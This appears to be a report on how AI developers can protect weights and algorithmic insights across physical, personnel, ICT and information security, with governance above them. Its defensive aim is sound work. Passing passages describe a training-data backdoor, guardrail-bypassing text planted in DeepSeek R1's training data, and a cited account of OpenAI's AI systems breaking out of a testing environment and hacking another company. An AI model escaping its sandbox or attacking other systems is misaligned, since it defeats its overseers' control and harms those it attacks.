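# Which security domains the protection of an AI system must cover, and how governance joins them

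## The four security domains and what they protect

Protective security is the work an organisation does to keep what it values safe from theft, tampering and disruption. Organisations usually divide that work into domains, each with its own specialists: locks and guards for buildings, vetting for staff, technical defences for computers, and rules about who may see which information. A governance layer above the domains sets priorities and assigns responsibility. Companies that build advanced AI systems need all of this, because a thief can break into a network, bribe an engineer, carry a disk out of a building or read a document left on a desk.

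Few thefts from AI companies are on the public record. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) as of December 2025, although attackers had breached leading AI companies in other ways and had got into Microsoft's email systems. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, knew of one irreversible leak, and perhaps a second, each involving a model among the best then available. The two statements are compatible, since a leak need not involve a break-in. The lack of confirmed thefts is also weak evidence that none occurred, because a company may never notice that someone copied a file and has little reason to announce it if it does.

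### What there is to protect

An asset is anything of value to an organisation. ISO's international standard *Security and resilience* (ISO 22340, 2024) applies the word to people, ideas, infrastructure and equipment. An asset need not belong to the organisation that protects it, which matters for AI developers because many of them rent their computers.

Model weights have drawn the most attention. RAND's report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, describes them as the crown jewels of an AI organisation, because someone who steals them avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a trained model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, meaning its structure before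 training, but may be able to work that out from the weights.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one working model. To benefit from an insight, the thief needs the chips, data and engineers to use it, or a buyer who has them. Some insights run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others can be explained in a few spoken sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend.

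Developers scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they often don't need to keep it secret, but they do have to worry about what someone else may have put into it. The source code that trains and runs the model is valuable both for what it does and for the insights often written into it.

Chips and data centres are costly to replace, and the model weights they hold are exposed. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to help defend AI developers against the most capable states, calls for tamper protection on the processor cores and memory of AI chips because data there is unencrypted during computation.

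The remaining domains are the staff and the running service. Employees are an asset because they have knowledge that exists nowhere else, and they are a way in for attackers because they hold the passwords and badges that give access to everything else. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that state actors are already trying to recruit insiders at US AI companies and to place their own people there through deceptive applications for remote jobs. The running service, meaning the model as customers use it, brings in revenue but also lets outsiders legitimately observe the model's behaviour. Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs as critical assets because a rival who collects enough of them can reverse-engineer the model or train a copy.

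### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify harms to an asset under three aims, called the CIA triad. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies the triad to AI systems.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see or copy something. In AI, the clearest example of a confidentiality breach is the theft of model weights. The thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place, so the owner finds nothing missing.

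Integrity means that data and systems remain authentic, with no unauthorised changes. One threat to integrity is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and later sets off with a trigger phrase. A coding model with a backdoor might write sound software for most users and insecure software for a chosen victim. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest commercial models are far bigger, so the claim that 250 documents would be enough for a model of any size is an extrapolation. The possibility is still worrying, because the more data a developer collects, the harder those 250 documents are to find.

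In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek later used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. The attack did not require access to DeepSeek's network or buildings.

Availability means that a system works when people need it. In a denial-of-service attack, for example, an attacker can flood a data centre with traffic until it stops responding to customers. Banerjee and Aarne think companies already protect availability well, because an outage immediately loses them revenue. That argument is convincing for services that customers pay for, but weaker for computers that a developer uses only for its own research, where an interruption delays future work without affecting customers. Thiergart and colleagues keep availability among their aims, and they expect states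 to have strong incentives both to acquire advanced AI and to stop rivals from acquiring it.

The aims can also conflict. A second copy of the weights in another building keeps them available if the first building burns down, but it gives a thief a second target. ISO therefore asks organisations to balance the three aims for each kind of information instead of maximising all of them.

### The domains, and governance above them

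The five domains in ISO 22340 are security governance and four others. The table shortens ISO's definitions and gives an example of each from an AI developer.

| Domain | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Physical controls that reduce the risk of unauthorised access and safeguard assets | Locked cages around servers |
| Personnel security | Gaining and maintaining assurance that a person is eligible and suitable to have access | A background check before hiring, and further checks afterwards |
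| Cybersecurity (here called ICT security) | Protection of digital systems from unauthorised digital access, harm or misuse | Prompt repair of flaws in server software |
| Information security | Protection of all information assets, in every form | A rule that only one team may read a training recipe |
| Security governance | The system by which an organisation directs and controls its security and holds people to account for it | A decision on whether the next million goes to vetting or to the network |

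The word "maintaining" matters in the definition of personnel security because a person who was trustworthy when hired may later fall into debt, grow resentful or come under pressure from a foreign government. A background check alone therefore satisfies only half of the definition.

According to ISO, cybersecurity covers not just office computers but also operational technology, the digital equipment that controls physical machinery. In a data centre, that would mean the systems that run the power supply and cooling. An attacker who switches off the cooling can stop the chips without accessing the model.

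Through governance, an organisation decides how much risk to accept, pays for the controls, and makes somebody responsible for the gaps between specialists. Governance does not stop intruders by itself. Because it differs in kind from the other four, it makes sense to speak of four domains with governance above them, even though ISO lists all five side by side.

### Why the names differ

Security frameworks divide the subject differently, mainly because each issuing organization starts from its own task.

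ISO/IEC 27002, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), is a widely used catalogue of controls. It focuses on protecting information, so it groups staff screening, building perimeters and protection against malicious software together under information security. *ICT Security Principles* (2024), from Norway's National Security Authority (NSM), focuses on protecting computer systems. It consists of technical and organisational measures and generally leaves out physical security and the human side, though NSM adds that organisations must also deal with weaknesses in those areas.

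Governments also disagree on the number of domains. Britain's Government Security Function has cyber, personnel, physical and technical security, with no separate domain for information. Australia has six domains (Australian Government, *PSPF Annual Release*, 2026), which the Australian Government Architecture website lists as governance, risk, information, technology (meaning cybersecurity), personnel and physical. Thiergart and colleagues, writing for AI developers, use network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain. They split ICT security into network and machine, and give suppliers a separate domain because a tampered chip or a poisoned dataset comes from outside the organisation.

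None of these schemes is wrong, but the differences between them can mislead. One company that reports it has covered information security may mean that it has vetted its staff, fenced its buildings and hardened its servers, while another may mean that it has a policy for marking documents. Anyone judging whether protection is complete should look at the controls under each heading rather than rely on the heading itself.

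The boundary between ICT security and information security causes the most trouble, partly because ISO 22340 places cybersecurity inside information security. This report uses narrower definitions from here on. ICT security protects computers, networks and the software on them, while information security protects content wherever it is, including on paper and in conversation. NSM makes a related distinction between an ICT system, which consists of hardware, software and infrastructure, and an information system, which also includes the data and the people who use it.

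When it is unclear whether a control belongs to information security or ICT security, one way to decide is to imagine the content printed on paper. A rule about who may read a training recipe still applies to the printout, so it belongs to information security. A software update on the server that stored the recipe doesn't protect the printout, so it belongs to ICT security. The test doesn't settle some cases, such as disk encryption, which uses a machine to protect content. Either team could reasonably own disk encryption, as long as one of them does.

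### One technique in three places

ISO says that its domains are "not mutually exclusive" and affect one another. The overlap is easiest to see by following one asset around an office.

Suppose a research team finds a cheaper way to train a model. An engineer sketches it on a whiteboard during a meeting, and a colleague writes it up as code and saves it in the company's repository. The secret is now on the whiteboard, in the repository and in the engineer's memory, and each place needs a different defence.

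The whiteboard needs physical security because a visitor, a cleaner or someone with a camera across the street can copy the sketch without a password. The repository needs ICT security because an intruder with a stolen login can download the code remotely. The engineer's memory needs personnel security because a rival can offer the engineer a job or a bribe, and people who like their work talk about it socially.

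Information security applies in all three places. Someone has to decide that the technique is sensitive and name the people who need it. Until then, no one has grounds to wipe the board after the meeting, restrict the repository folder or tell the engineer what not to discuss. The guards, the network team and the personnel department may each do their jobs well and still not know that the technique needs protection.

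Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use nearly the same example. A training recipe that exists as code, as internal documents and as its developers' knowledge can be stolen from the code or the documents, or drawn out of a developer in conversation. They conclude that matching each type of insight to its own control would be incomplete and possibly misleading, so they define a whole security posture for each level of threat instead. This argument is sound for insights but weaker for weights, which are very large files on servers that nobody can memorise. Even so, weights are stored on equipment in a building, and staff administer that equipment.

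The domains overlap in their controls as well as their assets. An electronic door lock is a physical control that runs on software, so an intruder on the network may be able to open the door. A physical security team that buys such a lock also takes on an ICT security problem, even if the ICT team doesn't know about the lock.

### Layered defence

Every control fails sometimes. Guards get distracted, software has flaws and background checks miss things. The standard response is layered defence, also called defence in depth or security in depth, which puts several controls between the attacker and the asset so that the asset is still protected if one fails.

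As a hypothetical example, if three controls each stop nine attempts in ten and fail independently of one another, only one attempt in a thousand gets past all three.

The condition of independence is hard to meet. Two copies of the same product share the same flaws, so an attacker who can defeat one can defeat the other. Thiergart and colleagues therefore call for two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, on links between sites. Controls from different domains tend to be even more independent. For example, a stolen password does not help much if the only computer that accepts it is in a guarded room.

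Layers are multiple controls along one route to an asset. They are easy to confuse with coverage, which means that every route has at least one defence. ISO's note on the term includes both ideas, that a system is only as strong as its weakest link and that other defences should remain when one control fails. In the example with the invented numbers, an attacker who finds a second route with no controls gets in every time, despite the three controls on the first route.

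A control that protects a model's weights can do little to protect a training technique. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues proposes a physical limit on how fast data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights, so that the weights stay there even if other measures fail. This is a good last layer of protection for the weights because they are so large. RAND puts the largest models at terabytes in size, and at an assumed limit of one megabit per second, a single terabyte would take about three months to leave. An engineer's thousand-character description of a training technique would pass through the same connection in less than a hundredth of a second. The engineer could also memorize the technique and leave with it, which the limit would not prevent.

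## Listing assets, attackers and attack routes

An organisation cannot tell whether every route to an asset has a defence until someone has listed the routes. Drawing up the list takes four steps:

1. List the assets, with every place that holds a copy.
2. Choose the most capable attacker to defend against.
3. List the routes open to that attacker.
4. Make one domain responsible for each route.

RAND's researchers have already identified many of the attackers and routes to consider. RAND (2024) defined five grades of attacker and listed 38 routes to model weights. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same grades and listed 44 routes to algorithmic insights. Listing the assets and deciding who is responsible for each route remain the organisation's own work, because nobody outside it knows where its copies are.

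### Assets and their copies

According to RAND, developers need to protect weights in five settings: training, research on the finished model, the company's internal use, the public service, and the premises of any customer who runs the model independently. A developer may therefore have to defend five sets of machines for one model, and it doesn't control the customer's machines.

People also make unplanned copies of the weights, such as backups and researchers' working copies. These usually get less protection than the original, so RAND counts poorly guarded extra copies as a separate attack route. It treats moving all the weights onto a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls.

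Insights spread much further. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention that they can end up in notebooks on personal devices, email attachments, chat logs, abandoned code, and drafts of papers and grant applications. They suggest several questions about each insight, including how complex it is, who needs it for their work, and whether an outsider could infer it from the product's behavior. How long it will stay valuable also matters, because some techniques give an advantage for only a few weeks before a rival finds them independently. It would make little sense to spend a year building a secure room to protect one of those.

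Suppliers hold copies as well, and so do their suppliers. In October 2026, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted research machines for Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company with more than 10,000 customers. They then reached Fireworks's development machines and more customer data through the provider (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). A different attack on Fireworks had come to light earlier that month. Notion, which makes workplace software, then announced that the Fireworks breaches had affected some of its customers. A Notion customer listing every place that held its data might have had to trace it from Notion to Fireworks and then to the cloud provider.

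### Five grades of attacker

The grades are called operational capacities, or OC1 to OC5. The table condenses RAND's definitions. Budgets are upper limits for a single operation.

| Grade | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
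| OC2 | Opportunistic attack by a professional | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
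| OC5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The grades describe operations, so the same group can appear at more than one grade. A capable hacker group that attacks at random counts as OC2, while a leading state works at OC4 in most operations and at OC5 for a few targets. Choosing which attacker to plan for therefore depends on how much they want the asset as well as who they are.

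RAND's OC3 category combines crime syndicates with insiders, who have much less money and expertise but start with access to the company's systems. RAND groups them because robust defence against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

The budgets exclude the tools and access an attacker already has. A state that has them can reuse them at little extra cost, so RAND warns against judging a system's safety by what an attack on it would cost from scratch.

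The attacker may be an AI system rather than a human team. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports OpenAI's account of how its AI systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company. The grades can still cover such attacks, because an operation's grade depends on roughly how many people it would take to do comparable work. A small group with good AI tools might therefore belong in a higher grade than its headcount suggests.

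The number of attempts also matters, because RAND's feasibility ratings give the chance that a single operation succeeds. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If each operation had a one in twenty chance of success, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### The matching security levels

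Each grade of attacker has a security level with the same number, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateurs, one at SL3 can likely thwart crime syndicates and insiders, and one at SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading states. RAND defines an SL5 system more cautiously, as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations. Even an organisation that does everything on the SL5 list has no assurance that it would withstand a determined superpower.

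The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the original scale WSL for weights and ISL (insight security level) for algorithmic insights. An organisation that wants to protect its insights also has to protect its weights to a suitable level, partly because someone with access to the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

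The step from SL2 to SL3 matters more than the even numbering suggests, because SL2 does not address insider threats. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A company's report that it meets SL2 therefore doesn't establish whether its own staff could steal the model.

Each level comes with a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures that experts would expect to see. RAND offers the benchmarks for calibration and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An organisation can miss an item and still be secure if it achieves the same goal another way.

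### How the route catalogues came about

RAND's 2024 catalogue lists 38 attack routes in nine categories. RAND interviewed 32 experts for it, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. Most of the others came from national security agencies, the security industry or independent AI work. RAND included a route if there was evidence that somebody had used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them knew of cases that had stayed secret.

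The experts then rated how feasible each route was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed the victim was an average technology company with SL1 defences, and counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. The ratings helped set the security levels. A measure against a route belongs in the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1 on that route. Eight routes scored 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so only a company worried about states needs to defend against them.

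The ratings are rough. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and RAND calls the scores a "center of mass" of opinion because some answers were not numbers and could not be averaged. The experts largely agreed about digital attacks and weaker attackers, but disagreed far more about physical access, human intelligence, supply chains, and what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do. The ratings are therefore least reliable for many of the routes outside ICT security and for the attackers that a leading developer has most reason to fear.

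Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their catalogue on interviews, a literature search and a May 2025 workshop with 20 experts, ten in person and ten who contributed separately. They used the same nine categories. The experts judged whether each route was feasible, and the team combined their answers into scores out of five. A high score may therefore mean that most experts thought the route possible, not that they thought it easy. Only one participant had expertise in supply chain attacks. The text refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the contents page lists no table of them, so it is hard to compare routes. The workshop also took place more than a year before publication, which is a long time because attackers' tools change fast.

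The two catalogues don't quite match. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe 38 of their 44 routes as inherited from the earlier work, which also lists 38, but only 30 routes appear by name in both. Eight routes from 2024 have no entry of their own in 2026, including password guessing and distillation (training a new model on another model's outputs). Eight of the routes described as inherited, including seduction and leaks through AI coding assistants, have no counterpart by name in 2024. A developer with both weights and insights to protect should work through both lists.

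Both catalogues also focus on theft. They leave out most of the ways an attacker might corrupt a model or shut it down, such as poisoning its training data or attacking a data centre's cooling, so an organisation has to add those routes itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive even for theft.

### Sorting the 44 routes by domain

The catalogue groups most routes by what the attacker does or gains access to, which does not determine who should defend against them. The table uses this report's own sorting, which assigns each route to the domain whose staff could do most to close it, or to governance if only senior management could close it.

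| Category | Routes | What the attacker does | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Uses software flaws to make a computer follow the attacker's commands | ICT 3 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 3 | Obtains and uses passwords or keys that belong to someone else | ICT 3 |
| Undermining the access control system | 2 | Defeats the encryption or the login system itself | ICT 2 |
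| Bypassing the access control system | 2 | Goes around it, through a configuration mistake or a forgotten copy | ICT 1, information 1 |
| AI-specific routes | 5 | Exploits AI software, or draws secrets out of a model or coding assistant | ICT 5 |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Bribes, threatens, seduces, plants or questions people, or gains a hold over the company | Personnel 6, governance 1 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 9 | Watches, listens, picks up stray signals, or reaches isolated networks and nearby devices | Physical 5, ICT 4 |
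| Unauthorised physical access | 9 | Reaches equipment or reads screens in person | Physical 9 |
| Supply chain | 4 | Comes in through a supplier, a false partner or outside code | ICT 2, information 1, governance 1 |
| **Total** | **44** | | **ICT 20, physical 14, personnel 6, information 2, governance 2** |

Of the 44 attack routes, 24 fall outside the ICT security team's responsibility. Sixteen of these involve human intelligence or physical access, and the other eight involve surveillance or supply chains.

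Surveillance took the most thought because the routes under "nontrivial access to data or networks" do not all belong to ICT security, although the name suggests they do. Some clearly belong there, such as attacks on wireless equipment, but several others are ways to look through a window or listen in a room. In 1945, the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which the Americans did not discover until 1952. A network team would have had no reason to examine the seal.

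Two attack routes were assigned to governance because no specialist can close them. An adversary may gain financial or legal leverage over a company through a seemingly innocent investment, or set up a fake company to propose a joint venture. Background checks on employees don't help with either, so the people who approve investors and partners have to vet them.

Some of the other choices are debatable. The ICT team could reasonably take five more routes:

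- forgotten copies of data
- wiretaps
- stray signals from equipment
- planted devices such as USB sticks
- attacks on electronic locks and cameras

That would raise ICT security's count to 25 and still leave 19 outside it. One could also lower the count by assigning social engineering, in which an attacker tricks employees into helping, to personnel security, and leaks through coding assistants to information security. ICT security would then have 18.

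The routes are not equally likely, so the totals are little help in dividing a budget. An armed takeover by a foreign military and an exposed password each count as one route. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list examples of routes that their experts thought feasible even for an OC1 amateur: exposed credentials, configuration mistakes, social engineering, former employees, and tampering with outside software. The table puts four of these five under ICT security, so a small company with little money should probably start there.

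Against stronger attackers, however, the same experts consistently ranked human intelligence gathering as their top concern, and they considered employees who let things slip in conversation or at conferences a major risk. Some physical routes also take little effort. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite 2016 experiments at 46 companies in eight countries, in which testers captured sensitive information in 91 percent of attempts just by looking around.

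Information security matters more than its two routes in the table suggest, because rules about who may know what reduce the damage on nearly every other route. For example, an engineer who takes a bribe can sell only what she knows. Real attacks usually combine routes from different categories, so if each route has a separate owner, each owner may see only part of the attack.

### Thefts on the public record

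Publicly known cases help little in estimating how likely each route is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights. Two reports since December 2025 describe something close to one, but neither changes that finding.

In the Fireworks case, the attackers obtained internal data, billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data", according to Greig. That last phrase is too broad to show that they stole model weights.

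The other concerns distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies warned that six China-based AI firms had used it on a large scale to extract capabilities from American models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Distillation doesn't involve taking the weights, so a developer could guard them perfectly and still lose much of their value.

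The public record also leaves out most state attacks. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone finds them. A company that waits for a confirmed case before preparing for OC4 may not start until long after the theft.

### A level for each asset

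An organisation can choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that aims for level 4 on its weights but stays at level 2 on its insights, because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

That may be a sensible choice, but level 2 is weak protection for knowledge that is largely in people's heads. It is meant to stop lone professionals making opportunistic attempts, while protection against crime syndicates and insiders begins at level 3. The developer would be accepting that a disgruntled researcher could take its techniques to a rival. That risk is easier to accept for an insight that the company plans to publish, or that others will soon discover, than for one that could keep it ahead for years.

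The main reason to stop at a lower level is the burden that higher levels place on staff and research. Levels 1 and 2 are mostly good practice and hardly affect daily work. At level 3 staff begin to notice the restrictions, although defence contractors already live with similar ones. Level 4 for insights restricts employees' lives outside work, with rules on foreign travel and social media. Level 5 bans remote work on protected insights and forbids anyone to belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas, so this last rule slows their research.

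These burdens are greater for insights than for weights at the same level. A developer can secure weights on a limited number of servers without changing how most people work, but to protect an insight it must restrict how its researchers talk to one another.

The experts at the 2025 workshop generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed on whether the highest security levels were worth the cost for a particular organisation. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted the value of physical measures such as shielded rooms, while those from the intelligence world mostly thought them essential against states. A company that asks only its computer specialists which level it needs will probably get advice that favours computer security over physical measures.

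Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some measures at levels 4 and 5, the top of the scale, might need government help as well as money, for example with vetting. *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important priority. Several of its authors work for firms that sell AI security services, which is a reason to be cautious about some of its recommendations, but less so about this one, since deterrence is a job for governments.

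Some of the work also takes years, particularly constructing secure buildings, vetting staff and checking hardware suppliers. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. A developer at SL3 that expects to need SL4 in three years would have to start work on the buildings and vetting now, before it knows whether its next model will be valuable enough for a state to target.

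## Physical security: data centres, offices and equipment

An intruder who can touch a server may be able to copy its storage, attach a device that records passwords, or switch it off. Physical security has to cover three kinds of site: data centres, which hold the weights and the chips; offices, where staff discuss their techniques; and the homes, hotels and airports that laptops pass through. The controls differ a good deal, since a developer can fence a data centre but can't control who enters an employee's hotel room.

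### Zones, delay and response

Security designers usually divide a site into nested zones. A data centre might have four: the grounds, the building, the server halls, and locked cages around particular racks. Fewer people can enter each zone than the one around it, so a delivery driver gets as far as the loading bay, a cooling engineer enters the hall with an escort, and only a few staff can open the cages.

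Each boundary has entry controls. A badge reader checks the card, and a PIN or fingerprint helps confirm that the right person is carrying it. Neither stops a second person from following the first through the open door, which is called tailgating. Turnstiles and airlocks (pairs of doors that never open at the same time) make tailgating harder.

Any barrier will eventually give way, so its purpose is to delay an intruder until guards arrive. This works only if the guards know the intruder is there.

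At a hypothetical site, a fence, a building door and a steel cage delay an intruder by 30, 90 and 180 seconds respectively, and guards need 240 seconds to reach the cage after an alarm. The barriers hold for 300 seconds in total, so the guards arrive with a minute to spare if the alarm sounds when the intruder reaches the fence. If it sounds only after the intruder gets through the building door, 180 seconds of delay remain and the guards arrive a minute late.

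| The alarm sounds when the intruder starts on | Delay still ahead | Guards need | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fence | 300 seconds | 240 seconds | Guards arrive with 60 seconds to spare |
| The building door | 270 seconds | 240 seconds | Guards arrive with 30 seconds to spare |
| The cage | 180 seconds | 240 seconds | Guards arrive 60 seconds too late |

Delaying an intruder helps only after an alarm has alerted someone to respond. If the only alarm is on the server cage, a fence that takes twice as long to climb does not improve the chance of stopping the intruder.

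The example leaves out the time guards spend deciding whether an alarm is real. If that takes 90 seconds, they arrive 30 seconds late even with an alarm on the fence. This is one reason to have cameras, which let a guard check an alarm quickly even though they don't delay an intruder. Whether late guards can still help depends on the intruder's aim. A thief has to carry the stolen equipment out, so guards who come a minute late may catch them at the fence, but someone who came to wreck the cooling pumps will already have done it.

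### Data centres

Servers and network equipment usually go in the innermost zones. Generators and cooling plant often stand outside the building because they need air and fuel, so an attacker who wants to stop the chips may not need to enter the server hall. This outdoor equipment needs its own fences and alarms.

Barriers don't delay people the staff let in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention attackers who posed as janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank and installed keyloggers, devices that record what people type. Organisations can defend against this by confirming the visit with the contractor's employer, escorting the visitor, and fitting racks with sensors that detect movement or an opened door. A rack sensor is useful only if someone compares its alerts with the list of planned maintenance.

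Security equipment can help an attacker. In March 2021, intruders gained access to video from customers of Verkada, which makes networked security cameras. A camera in a server hall may show the guards' routine, and one in an office may show what is written on a whiteboard.

In the most extreme case, an attacker may use an army. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country, and private guards could not have held them off for long. A developer's main options against such an attacker are to choose carefully the country where it keeps its machines and to arrange for staff to destroy the encryption keys before the attacker reaches them.

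### The 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026 Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the leading cloud provider. According to the company's account, reported by Fortune (2026), drones struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged buildings and disrupted their power, and in some cases water from fire suppression did further harm. At one UAE site, according to an AWS notice quoted by 404 Media, firefighters shut off power to both the facility and its generators while they fought the fire, so the generators could not provide backup power.

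AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which can take over from one another after a local failure such as a fire. The strikes took out two of the three zones in the UAE region at once and impaired one in Bahrain, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. The zones were not independent enough to withstand an attack on several of them on the same day, so recovery plans that relied on multiple zones in one region failed, and core storage, database and computing services went down.

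Estimates of the recovery time grew quickly. AWS first said it would need "at least a day" to restore power and connectivity, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon*. At the end of April, AWS was still suspending customers' bills, and Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that the disruption would last several more months.

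In September, AWS told customers that it could not restore data they had kept only in one of the UAE zones or only in the Bahrain region. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) adds that the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones, more than the single site AWS had reported in March, and exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand. AWS said most customers had resumed operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying data that remained accessible (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

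An AI developer in the same position could save its weights by keeping an encrypted copy in a distant region. If it copied a training run there once a day, it would lose at most a day of training. Replacing the chips would be harder. One AWS partner told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce AI computing capacity is. A developer whose data centre burns down may therefore still have its model but nowhere to run it, so a recovery plan needs reserved capacity elsewhere as well as a backup.

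The UAE has since considered putting data centres underground, according to *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* in Tom's Hardware. That would protect the servers from drones, but power lines and cooling equipment would still have to reach the surface.

### When a cloud provider owns the building

A developer that rents its computers doesn't control the data centre's guards or fences, but it can choose the region, decide where its backups go, and hold its own encryption keys. TeleGeography points out that AWS customers are responsible for their own remote backups, so a customer without one can lose its data even if AWS suspends its bill.

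Attacks aimed at a data centre provider can also harm its customers. Haranas reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. A customer with no military connection could lose its servers because of the provider's other business, which is a reason to ask who else uses a site before choosing it.

Encryption reduces how much a customer has to trust the provider's staff, but it protects stored data better than a running model. A technician who removes an encrypted disk cannot read it without the key. AI chips, however, compute on unencrypted data, so while a model is running the customer depends on the provider's entry controls and tamper protection. The customer should ask who can enter the hall, whether other tenants share it, how long the provider keeps entry records, and what happens to broken drives. The answers are of little use unless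 the contract lets the customer check them, so governance has to cover the contract too.

### Offices

Guarding one site would be simpler than guarding two, but in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) thought it would be extremely hard to get leading engineers to move to a data centre in the desert. Developers will therefore keep valuable knowledge in city offices, which may face other people's windows across the street.

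Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines and laptops, although this was likely to become rarer. RAND's benchmark for level 2 already requires developers to keep weights only on servers, so one forgotten copy on a laptop puts a company below that benchmark, however secure its data centre is.

For algorithmic insights, an attacker may need only to see or hear something. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give examples at several distances:

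- A commercial directional microphone has an effective range of 150 metres.
- In 1980 US drug agents used a telescope to read the labels on containers in an apartment across the street.
- In 2014 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of objects, such as a bag of crisps, that vibrated as people talked.
- In 2004 Australian intelligence officers posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and planted listening devices in the cabinet room.

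The laboratory demonstration shows only what is possible, and most of the risk probably comes from simpler methods. In the 2016 experiments, testers tried to capture information just by looking around offices, and 49 percent of attempts took less than 15 minutes.

The basic controls are cheap. Staff can seat teams doing sensitive work away from outside windows, fit blinds or privacy film, clear desks and wipe whiteboards. Zoning works in offices too, with reception and visitor meeting rooms on one side of a controlled door and research areas on the other.

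Some leading laboratories had adopted such arrangements by late 2026. According to a November *Financial Times* investigation, summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to wall off parts of its offices, and it puts private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* (McKay) cites earlier reporting by the same newspaper that OpenAI had fingerprint scanners, computers without an internet connection, and limits on discussing projects in shared spaces.

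The November account relies on a person familiar with each company's plans, so it shows what the companies have arranged but not how strictly staff follow the rules. Meta's rule is sensible because it grants access by need rather than rank, and a senior executive's badge is an attractive target for theft. These measures mainly stop visitors and other teams, and do much less to stop people who work there. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) describes one such case, in which prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room.

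### Homes and travel

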